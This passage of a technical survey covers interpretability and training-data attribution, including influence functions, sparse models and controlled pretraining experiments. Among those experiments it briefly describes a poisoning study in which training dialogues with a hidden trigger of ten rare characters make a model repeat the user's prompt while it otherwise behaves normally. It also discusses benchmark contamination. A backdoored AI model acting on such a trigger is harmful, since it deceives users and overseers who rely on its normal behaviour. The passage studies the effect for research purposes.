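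But a larger model does take more computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. The second estimate assumes more features and more training text, so the computation grows faster than the number of parameters. Researchers also can't substitute a small model when they want to study an ability that appears only in large ones, as with the multiple-choice questions. Model size therefore mainly increases the computation the tools need, while long prompts and vague labels increase the amount of human work.

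### Training models that are easier to read

Researchers can train a model that is less tangled from the start, instead of untangling an ordinary one. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on short children's stories. Each MLP block in their main model has 8,192 neurons and uses the TopK rule from sparse autoencoders to keep only 8 neurons active on each token.

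As a test of how interpretable the neurons are, GPT-4o mini described 100 of them based on the texts that activated them most. It then used each description to predict which of 20 new texts would activate the neuron. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Neurons per MLP block | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the same prediction loss | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, with the same width | 8,192 | 66.7% |
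| Sparse, with 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 86.6% |

Circuits in the sparse model are small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Switching off all but 11 neurons left the probability at 95% of its normal value, while switching off only those 11 reduced it to 20%. For 14 of 15 other prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough, with a median of 12. These circuits contain only MLP neurons, so, like Anthropic's graphs, they don't explain where the heads attend.

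Because the model's real units are known, researchers can also use it to check the tools they apply to ordinary models. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one MLP block, giving both the correct numbers of total and active features. They then compared what each neuron writes to the residual stream with its closest match among the learned features. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. This supports Anthropic's choice of transcoders, but 0.709 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, even though the transcoder was given the correct feature counts, which no researcher would have for Haiku.

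The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per block as the ordinary model, which has 1,024, to predict text equally well. The researchers are optimistic because, in their experiments, the width needed grew slowly as they allowed fewer active neurons. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 should take only about 2.3 times the width. However, this trend comes from 35 tiny models trained on very simple text. Studying a sparse model also explains only that model, so to benefit from this approach, a company would have to train its commercial models this way from the start and accept the extra cost.

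### Complete explanations or narrower ones

Researchers also disagree about what to aim for. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms, from pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by how well they do on safety-related tasks. Ameisen and colleagues describe an ambitious goal for circuit research, a diagram that holds for every input and whose parts and connections all have a clear meaning. They say their graphs fall short because each holds for only one prompt.

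The argument for a complete explanation is that a partial one may leave out the part that matters. For example, the graph for the disguised malware request was least informative about the most suspicious part of the prompt. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this research. A company would be making this mistake if it declared a model safe after tracing a few harmless answers.

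Researchers are far from a complete explanation even for ten tokens, and they have no agreed test for whether an explanation is complete. A narrower claim is easier to check. For example, a company can decide whether the error rates of Google's rolling-window probe are acceptable without knowing how Gemini represents a cyberattack. But the probe doesn't explain the model's response. If attackers phrase their requests in a new way, the error rates may no longer apply, and someone has to collect new examples and measure the rates again.

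## Finding the training documents behind an answer

An attribution graph can show that Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" through features for Texas, but not which training documents it learned the capital from. Researchers use training-data attribution to look for those documents. With a reliable method, an engineer could remove the documents behind an unwanted behavior, and a publisher could claim payment for text that contributed to a model's answers.

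### Retraining without one document

The ideal test is leave-one-out retraining. An experimenter trains a model on all n documents, trains it again from scratch on all of them except document z, and compares how well the two models predict the same answer. Let θ* be the parameters after the first run and θ*₋z those after the second. Let L(θ, q) be the loss on a question and its answer q, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that answer. Then

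effect of z on q = L(θ*₋z, q) − L(θ*, q)

If the probability of "Austin" is 0.80 with the document and 0.72 without it, the effect is −ln 0.72 + ln 0.80 ≈ 0.105. A positive number means the document supported the answer.

Testing each document's influence takes a separate training run. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used a copy of English Wikipedia with about 196 million sentences. Even for a model of only 356 million parameters, testing every sentence would take about 22,000 years at an optimistic one hour per run.

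Even with unlimited computing power, the effect of a single document can be hard to measure. Two training runs on the same data produce somewhat different models if the random seed changes, and this variation can hide the document's effect. Repetition can also hide it, as it did for facts stated twice in a prompt. Thousands of web pages state the capital of Texas, so each page gets a score near zero, although together they taught the model the fact.

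### The influence function

An influence function estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining without retraining. It comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. The derivation has five steps:

1. Assume that training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss, (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, zᵢ).
2. Add ε · L(θ, z) to that average, which gives document z some extra weight. At ε = 0 nothing has changed, and at ε = −1/n the document is gone.
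3. At a minimum the slope is zero, so (1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(θ, zᵢ) + ε ∇L(θ, z) = 0.
4. Differentiate this with respect to ε. At ε = 0, the result is H · dθ/dε + ∇L(θ*, z) = 0, where H is the Hessian of the average training loss. The parameters therefore move at the rate dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z).
5. Multiply by −1/n to remove the document, and by the gradient of the loss on q to see how the answer changes.

The result is

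effect of z on q ≈ (1/n) ∇L(θ*, q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

The two gradients describe how the document and the answer would each change the parameters, and the score is high if they point the same way. H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises as the parameters change. Parameters can move further in a direction where this loss is nearly flat.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and the loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)². Training on 1, 2, 3 and 6 sets θ to their mean, 3, so the loss on a query of 5 is 2. Without the 6, θ would be 2 and the loss would be 4.5, so removing the 6 actually raises the loss by 2.5. The gradients are −2 for the query and −3 for the 6, and H is 1, so the formula estimates an increase of ¼ × (−2) × 1 × (−3) = 1.5. The estimate is too low because removing one of four examples is a large change, while the formula extrapolates from a tiny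 one.

With billions of documents, this error should be small for any single one. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. Language models break both assumptions, which is a more serious problem. Developers rarely train a model until its loss stops falling, and the loss is often flat or curved downward in some directions. If it is perfectly flat in even one direction, H⁻¹ does not exist. Engineers usually handle this by adding a small constant to the curvature, called damping. But Sindlinger and colleagues cite research from 2022 showing that such fixes change what the formula estimates, so the result is no longer the leave-one-out effect.

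### Gradients too large to store

The formula requires a gradient for every document, and each gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The gradients for a billion documents would take up 16 exabytes, about 145 times as much as Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2. Recomputing the gradients for each new question would avoid the storage, but it takes about as much computation as training on all the documents once. The Hessian for such a model is even larger, with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

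*dattri-LLM*, a software library for attribution (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), can save some of the storage without losing accuracy. Each token's contribution to the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two lists of numbers, the token's input to the matrix and the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The library can store these lists instead of the full gradient. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a text of 512 tokens, this takes 4.2 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. The saving disappears at 2,048 tokens, so the method doesn't help with long documents.

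Random projection saves much more space, but it is approximate. It multiplies each gradient by random matrices to get a much shorter list of numbers, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. A common choice is to keep 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers per weight matrix. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 weight matrices in its layers, so each document would take about 1.8 megabytes, and a billion documents would take about 1.8 petabytes.

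The Hessian needs a separate approximation. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, makes three simplifications:

- It replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, so that a little damping is enough to make it invertible.
- It ignores interactions between different weight matrices.
- Within each weight matrix, it treats the inputs and the output gradients as independent, so it can store one small table for each.

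For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the two tables have about 34 million entries in total, while the full table would have 281 trillion. A refinement called EK-FAC measures the curvature in each direction more accurately but requires another pass over the data.

With shortcuts like these, Liu and colleagues ran several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 processors. But each run scored only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. K2-Horizon 375B's training data contained about 65 million times as many.

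### Influence, keyword search and exact matches

Grosse and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, using EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse's team judged from the highest-scoring examples that the method responded mostly to surface features of the text and less to its meaning. The examples became more abstract in larger models.

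In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They concluded that models answer reasoning questions by drawing on documents that demonstrate a method. The 500 most influential documents included ones supporting the answer for only 30% to 55% of factual questions.

TrackStar (Chang et al., 2025) uses random projection to shorten the gradients, then estimates curvature from the shortened gradients. It did worse than BM25 at finding documents that state a given fact. BM25 is a keyword search from the 1990s that favours documents sharing rare words with the query, and it doesn't use the language model.

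This isn't necessarily a failure, because the documents that state a fact may not be the ones that taught it to the model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies that trace facts also find influential documents that never state the fact but make the answer more likely in other ways, such as by mentioning the right name often. Nobody knew which documents had taught the models in these studies, so nobody could tell a wrong score from a surprising but correct one.

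OLMoTrace takes an answer from one of the OLMo models, whose training data is public, and searches trillions of training tokens for long passages that match the answer word for word. Barez and colleagues call this verbatim data attribution. A match proves that the passage was in the training data, which is useful for checking a quotation or spotting copied text. OLMoTrace doesn't test whether the model would have answered differently without that passage, and it can't find documents that state the same fact in other words.

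### Removing the text and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on cases where they had good evidence of which text had taught the model:

1. They found every sentence in the training text with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed it.
2. They trained one model on the full text and another from scratch on what was left.
3. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the other model got wrong, since the removed sentences had probably taught the model those answers.
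4. They had each attribution method rank the training sentences for these questions, and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed text.

The models had the design of GPT-2, with 125 million parameters for up to 1.3 billion tokens of training text and 356 million for more. For grammar, the text came from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed documents, and each question asked which of two sentences the model found more probable. These are the results for the largest amount of text, 5.6 billion tokens:

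| Removed text | Example pair | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy after removal | Only the full model right | Only the other model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns such as "himself" | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 | 103 of 1,000 |
| Words such as "anymore" | I'm not playing / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| "There are" with a quantifier | There are few / all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
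| "Which" or similar with a noun | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 | 49 of 1,000 |

For "anymore" and "there are", almost every change in the last two columns was a loss, so the removed text is very likely the cause. For "himself", the model lost 354 answers after the relevant sentences were removed, but it also gained 103, and Sindlinger and colleagues can't explain the gains. Some of the losses may therefore be accidents of training too.

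They compared K-FAC, TrackStar and GradSim, which ignores curvature and only compares the shortened gradients. The scores are the share of the top ten sentences that came from the removed text:

| Removed text | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | Keyword search (BM25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns such as "himself" | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Words such as "anymore" | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | Worse than K-FAC |
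| "There are" with a quantifier | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | Worse than K-FAC |
| "Which" or similar with a noun | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | About the same as K-FAC |

K-FAC did best on all four. Keyword search got a perfect score on "himself", but the test made this easy. The researchers had removed sentences by searching for these pronouns, and the two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun, so a search for text that has "himself" and lacks "herself" will return removed sentences almost automatically. The pairs for "anymore" differ in the negation, so keyword search looks for "not", which is common in all kinds of text.

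These pairs also improve the scores for influence functions. The researchers ranked sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, which cancels out much of what the two have in common. Someone investigating a real answer has no matching incorrect sentence to subtract. When the researchers used only the correct sentence, the results were similar for "there are" and "which", but much worse for "himself" and "anymore".

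### Which sentences taught the facts

For facts, the researchers used relations such as the one between Warsaw and Poland. They removed every sentence that mentioned both names, and also sentences that mentioned only one of them if that name was fairly rare. A model had to choose the right name from an average of about 32 candidates, and its answer counted only if it was right for all three wordings of the question.

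Removing the relevant sentences had little effect. The model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia gave the right answer for 20.5% of the 3,221 facts that its text supported well enough, and for 17.3% when trained without those sentences. The second model lost 261 of the first model's correct answers and gained 158 new ones. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that some gains happened because a wrong answer became less likely. For example, without text about Warsaw, the model might stop naming Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained each model only once and gave the two models their text in different orders. If ordinary variation between runs produced most of the gains, it probably produced a similar number of the losses, and the test would then include many facts that have no source in the removed text.

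TrackStar did best on the facts that remained in the test, with K-FAC close behind. At most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both names for the Wikipedia model, and at most 35% for the model trained on Common Corpus. This is far better than chance, because the methods searched a sample of 5 million sentences plus the removed ones. If 100 of those sentences mention both names, a random choice would be right 0.002% of the time. Keyword search did worse because two versions of a question, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", differ only in the country, so any sentence about France ranks as high as one about Paris and France. It improved a lot when it used only the correct version.

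Most of the other sentences were related to the answer. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Such sentences are far more common than ones with both, and a model may be more likely to answer "Paris" to any question if the name appears often in its training data. But 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high ranking to a step that rescales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. The fragments therefore probably rank high because of the method, not because the model learned anything from them.

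The grammar results had similar near misses. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "The boy hurt himself" is right, even though it doesn't contain "himself". The removed sentences that K-FAC did find usually contained the same word as the question. This was true of 96% of its hits for "himself" and 79% for words such as "anymore". A method that had picked up the general rule might find more examples with "herself" or "themselves".

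### Model size and the limits of the test

The amount of training text made little difference to the scores for three of the constructions, but for "himself", K-FAC recovered clearly more of the removed text from models trained on less. Sindlinger and colleagues think that larger models draw on a wider range of related sentences. The small models are weak evidence for this, because the one trained on 68 million tokens got only 58.1% of the pronoun questions right before the removal and 61.7% after it. At that size, chance mostly determined which questions counted as learned from the removed text.

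Small choices in the test also affect the scores. The tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens but keeps "herself" as one, and adding up log-probabilities favours shorter sentences. Correcting for length raised K-FAC's score for pronouns from 30.3% to 46.2% and lowered its score for "anymore" from 50.9% to 27.5%, with only 8 questions left. The ranking of the three methods stayed the same.

The filters were imperfect too. In a manual check, the filter for "which" questions found 62% of the real examples, and 62% of its removals were correct. If an attribution method then found an example the filter had missed, that result counted as a mistake.

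The methods generally recovered more removed text for questions the model had learned to answer from that text than for other questions, which counts in favour of influence functions. A keyword search wouldn't be expected to show this difference, since it gives the same results whether or not the model learned anything. The difference was small for pronouns and "which" questions.

Even the largest model in this study has about a thousandth as many parameters as K2-Horizon 375B, and the methods searched only about 3% of the smaller model's training sentences. Retraining larger models would be expensive, so nobody knows whether the results of 30% to 86% for grammar and 26% to 35% for facts would hold for them.

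### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the final parameters, so they ignore the order in which the model read its documents. Trajectory methods follow the training run instead. They ask what would have happened if the model had skipped document z in the one step where it appeared, with every other step using the same documents as before. With plain gradient descent, the effect on the loss is approximately

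η ∇L(θ_T, q)ᵀ · [product of (I − ηₜHₜ) over all later steps t] · ∇L(θₛ, z)

Here s is the step that used document z, T is the end of training and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The document's gradient determines how it first changed the parameters. The product in the middle describes how later steps weaken or redirect this change before training ends. The formula does not assume that training reached a minimum.

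Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, looked for the sources of error in such estimates. They repeated training runs without one example in one step, so they knew the true effects, and calculated the rank correlation with the estimates. The largest avoidable error came from the optimizer. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but almost all language models train with AdamW, which remembers earlier gradients and scales the step for each parameter separately. These are the correlations with the old formula and with one that Deng and colleagues derived for AdamW:

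| Model and text | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, training to follow instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, training to follow instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error comes from treating each training step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the document. That is discouraging for pre-training, because runs are long. K2-Horizon 375B had 450,000 steps, so an estimate for a document from the first week would involve hundreds of thousands of approximations. Deng and colleagues tested their formula only on much shorter runs.

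### Disagreement between methods

The choice of method would matter less if different methods usually ranked the same documents highest. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares twelve methods from four families: those based on gradients, the model's own activations, separate models that measure similarity of meaning, and shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and had every method score 1,000 documents in each case.

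Methods from different families mostly ranked documents differently. The rank correlation between gradient methods and similarity of meaning was negligible. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher (guessing would be right 50% of the time). Only pairs of methods from the same family consistently reached 75% accuracy. Among pairs from different families, only those combining shared words with similarity of meaning exceeded 65%.

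Even within the gradient family, methods with and without a curvature correction had almost no rank correlation, although they did well on the pairwise test. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that these methods agree on the relative importance of documents, but a method that ranked the documents in reverse order would pass their test as easily as one that agreed, because the test fits a new weight for every question and the weight can be negative. The low rank correlation is therefore the safer guide. None of these comparisons shows which method is right, because the study did no retraining to check them against.

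### Tracing parts of the model instead of answers

Some of the trouble comes from using the loss on the answer. A sentence about Paris affects many predictions, including spelling, grammar and names, and its gradient mixes all of them. But the derivation works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters. If φ is the strength of a feature on some text, its gradient replaces the gradient of the loss on q in the influence formula. A positive score then means φ would be higher without the document.

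Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) pursue this idea in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which traces interpretable units inside language models to their origins in the training data. A circuit shows which heads and features produced an answer, and this kind of attribution would show which training text produced those heads and features. In a related 2026 study cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, scores based on the loss found examples related to general concepts in a question, while scores based on an internal concept found the trait under study more directly. But changing φ leaves H⁻¹ the same, so the doubts about minima, curvature and repeated documents still apply.

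### Uses that do not need exact answers

Matlin and colleagues defend attribution, arguing that researchers should judge it by whether it helps developers choose better training data. In their view, an attribution score only has to suggest a hypothesis worth testing. If the most influential documents for a skill have something in common, a developer can make a planned change to the training data and measure the result, so a wrong guess wastes one trial run.

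In a 2025 study, Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the source of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. The scores for whole documents mixed up toxic passages with common function words and with single odd tokens in harmless text. The researchers then scored individual tokens, subtracted the influence on non-toxic text, and penalised about 2% of tokens during training. In models of up to a billion parameters, this cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little damage to fluency.

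The first scores were a poor guide to which documents to remove, but they led to an intervention that worked. Matlin and colleagues point out that the study didn't try the method on a different collection of text or compare it with a simple classifier for toxic words, which might do as well with much less computation. They say their own position would fail if rules derived from attribution could not beat such simple filters using the same total resources. They also warn that documents that were influential before may be of little use in the next training run, because the model has already learned what they contain.

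This defence does not apply when rankings are used to pay authors or assign blame, because no trial run follows and the payment or blame is based directly on the ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors could lead to unfair compensation. Schoenegger and Roth add that, because the methods disagree so much, someone could choose the one whose ranking supports their claim.

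## Ten experiments on training data in one training run

In a controlled pretraining experiment, a researcher changes the training text in one known way and trains a model on it. This gives much better evidence of cause than an influence estimate, but a full training run is expensive, and researchers can usually answer only one question with it.

### Confounders in scraped text

It takes less compute to use an existing model and count what appears in its training text. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) cites ten studies that relate a model's knowledge of facts to how often two names, such as "Paris" and "France", appear in the same document. Models tend to know facts whose names often appear together.

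But these pairs of names may differ from other pairs in many ways. For example, each name may also be more common on its own. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model answers 90% of questions correctly when the answer is a common name and 30% when it is a rare one, and that the pairing makes no difference. If 80% of frequent pairs have a common name as the answer, but only 20% of rare pairs do, then the model's accuracy is

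- on frequent pairs: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%
- on rare pairs: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%

The pairing seems to be worth 36 percentage points, although it has no effect at all.

A researcher who suspects this can limit the comparison to pairs with equally common names, but that works only for confounders someone has thought of and can count. In *Let's Develop Data Probes to Fundamentally Understand How Data Affects LLM Performance*, Wang, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) point out that the true distribution of real text is largely unknown. Nobody can list everything that varies along with the property under study. The training text may also contain the test questions, in which case a high score may come from memorization.

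Nadkarni and colleagues therefore changed the data. They used two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose training text and checkpoints are public:

1. They found facts that a model first answered correctly at a particular checkpoint and kept answering correctly afterwards.
2. They went back to the previous checkpoint. In the text that came next, they replaced every document that mentioned both names with an unrelated one.
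3. They repeated that stretch of training and asked the questions again.

Accuracy fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above what the model would score by always giving the most common answer. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, the model learned none of the facts. Its accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so the replacements had not simply damaged the model. The pairing therefore matters, but documents with only one of the names probably matter too. The second change was also much larger, replacing 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% for the first.

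The experiment covers only short stretches early in training, and the model may already have learned something about each fact from earlier text. Training twice from the same state on the same text also gave slightly different results, which the researchers attribute to how the work is divided among processors. They repeated each of these runs five times to measure this variation.

### A neuron with three apparent meanings

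The text a researcher uses to analyse a model can be just as misleading. BERT, which Google released in 2018, turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the result depended on where the sentences came from:

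| Source of the sentences | What the most active ones had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions on the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket or briefcase |

A researcher with only one of these sources would have found a clear meaning and probably stopped there.

Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 20 of the 25 sets that activated a neuron most, and in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 27 of 33 sets for random directions, even though there was no reason to expect those directions to mean anything. A consistent pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron or direction represents it. Across four sources, the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

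Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the ten sentences that most activate any given direction often lie close together and resemble each other. Each source also occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could tell the four sources apart with high accuracy. The sentences that most activate a direction in two sources therefore come from different regions and have different things in common.

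They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly follows this advice by using the Pile, a collection of many kinds of text, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum activation in only one kind of text. Researchers also label the features in large dictionaries using the texts that activate them most, so those labels may depend on the choice of text.

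### The ten changes

Several experiments may fit into one training run if each changes only a little of the training text. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) tried this in *Train Once, Answer All*, running ten experiments while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. Together the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the total.

| Experiment | Tokens changed | Change to the training text | Repeats an earlier study |
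|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 26 million | Added paraphrases of four texts about invented subjects | No |
| Mathematics | 180 million | Added computer-generated school problems with solutions | No |
| Contamination | 106 million | Added benchmark questions with their answers | Yes |
| Odd strings | 246 million | Added dialogues, most with unusual tokens at the end | Yes |
| Verbatim completion | 1.1 billion | Removed 1,000 passages that an earlier model had memorised | Yes |
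| Watermarks | 210 million | Added random noise to the tokens' lists of numbers | No |
| Poisoning | 235 million | Added dialogues with a hidden trigger | Yes |
| Forgetting | 19 million | Replaced all the text in nine training steps | Yes |
| News | 152 million | Added news articles, some in up to 100 copies | No |
| Random swaps | 1.5 billion | Swapped in other text from the same source | No |

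Another research group designed the last experiment without knowing the details of the others. The paper gives no results for that experiment or the one with news articles, so it reports results for eight of the ten experiments.

The baseline was OLMo-2-1B, an existing open model. The new model had the same design and random starting parameters, and it trained on the same text in the same order, except for the experiments' changes to the data. After 90,000 steps, the researchers gradually lowered the learning rate to zero over another 10,000. They did the same with a copy of the original model from step 90,000, so both models finished at step 100,000. Because they used this copy, they didn't have to train a baseline from scratch.

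The run took 15 days on eight Nvidia H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. Ten separate runs would have taken about five months on the same machine. The changes did little harm. On 10,000 benchmark questions that none of the experiments had added to the training data, the new model answered 55.15% correctly, compared with 55.51% for the baseline.

### Contamination and copied text

For the contamination experiment, the researchers added 8,000 questions four times each, 5,000 questions 12 times, 2,000 questions 36 times and another 2,000 questions 144 times. They left out 10,000 other questions as a control. Four copies raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

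The larger effect is clear, but the smaller one is close to the margin of error. If the groups are random samples, the difference between a group of 8,000 questions and one of 10,000 has a standard error of about 0.75 points. In a related test, the researchers added questions only early in the run, and most of the effect had gone by the end. Adding four copies still had a statistically significant effect, while adding some larger numbers of copies did not. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed systematically. Even a controlled experiment can have a confounder if its groups are not alike.

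The verbatim experiment tested whether a model can reproduce a passage that was not in its training text:

1. The researchers gave the baseline model the first 25 tokens of documents it had trained on, and found 1,000 for which it produced the next 25 exactly.
2. They searched the new model's training text for these passages and replaced every sequence that contained one.
3. They trained the new model and gave it the same openings.

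The model completed 74.4% of the passages word for word. Many of the memorised passages were software licences and other standard text. A licence with a different year or name at the top counts as a different passage, so the model probably learned the rest of the wording from near copies that remained in the training text. An exact quotation from a model therefore may not prove that the source was in its training data.

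The other three replications also agreed with the earlier studies. Rare tokens at the end of a dialogue made it easier to detect afterwards that the model had trained on that dialogue. A trigger of ten identical rare characters made the model repeat the user's prompt, though the model behaved normally without the trigger. In the forgetting experiment, the model predicted a batch of text best about 25 steps after training on it, and the improvement then gradually faded.

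However, these replications repeat the earlier findings, not the exact figures. For example, the original verbatim study reported about 40%, while the replication found 74.4%. Some difference is unsurprising because the models and data differed, but a replication would still have counted as a success if another experiment had made its effect somewhat larger or smaller.

### Setting the frequency of a fact

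The knowledge experiment used four texts about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, so the rest of the training text should contain nothing about them. This avoids a confounder in studies of real facts, which may also appear elsewhere in the training text. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to the right answers to questions about the texts. If the probability was below a rising target, the algorithm doubled the number of paraphrases in the next stretch of training, and if it was above, the algorithm halved the number. Later in the run, the researchers limited how much the number could change at once, because the doubling had caused spikes.

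At the end of training, the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. It had been trained on about 6.5 million tokens of paraphrases per text, or 0.003% of its training data. These figures give only a rough estimate of how much text a model needs to learn a fact. The number of paraphrases depended on how well the model was doing, so the experiment doesn't show how recall would change at a fixed frequency. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases, and they may be less informative than natural text.

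### Testing whether the experiments interfere

Sharing a run creates a new possible confounder, because one experiment may affect the outcome of another. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i when the run contains the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if

Yᵢ({i}) and Yᵢ({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution, for every i and every set T of other experiments.

To check this directly for ten experiments, a researcher would have to train a model on every combination, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk use short runs instead. They take a partly trained checkpoint of the baseline and train it for 100 steps, with about 1% of the text replaced by the text of one experiment, j. Then they measure every outcome i and compare it with the outcome when they add nothing:

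D(i, j) = Yᵢ({j}) − Yᵢ(∅)

If the experiments do not interfere, D(i, j) should be close to zero whenever i and j differ. Another short run includes all the experiments at once.

The researchers first tried this test on ten benchmarks they expected to affect each other. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, so the test can detect interference. They found no significant effects between their own experiments. The results were similar with a later checkpoint and with larger OLMo models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

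To judge whether a change is larger than ordinary drift, the researchers trained a checkpoint on unchanged text for 2,000 steps and measured each outcome 20 times. If an accuracy moved between 50% and 52%, they would treat any change of up to 2 points as noise. The test can miss small interactions, and it can also miss slow ones because 100 steps are a thousandth of the full run. It does not apply to the verbatim experiment, which depends on certain passages being absent throughout training.

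The researchers recommend sharing a training run only when each experiment changes little of the text and no two experiments target similar behaviours. This rules out many experiments on the overall mixture of training data, such as making half of it computer code.

The researchers also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters on text with the same changes. Contamination had a larger effect on larger models. The prompt-repeating trigger worked even in the smallest model, but that model learned almost nothing from the mathematics problems. Results from small models may therefore not apply to larger ones, and even the largest of these three has less than a hundredth as many parameters as K2-Horizon 375B. The researchers estimate that training even a model with 7 billion parameters on proportionally more text would take several weeks on 128 processors.

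### Planting passages at random

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues planted text in the training data of larger models to study memorisation. In existing models, it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it is simple or because it was repeated. The researchers randomly assigned book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the passages with 64 copies are, on average, no simpler than those with none. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched the planted text from the original corpus, so that the copy counts would be correct.

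They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with and without the planted text, which made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus. With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion. The larger models memorised text from fewer copies than the smaller ones. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, a model had forgotten them by the end. Models memorised more when the copies appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run.

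Memorising test questions did not reliably help models answer similar ones. In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two nouns belongs in a blank, and the questions often come in pairs that differ slightly and have opposite answers. Models that had trained on one question of a pair did worse on the other than on new questions, and may have been repeating the memorised answer. The advantage from memorising a question could also disappear when its format changed.

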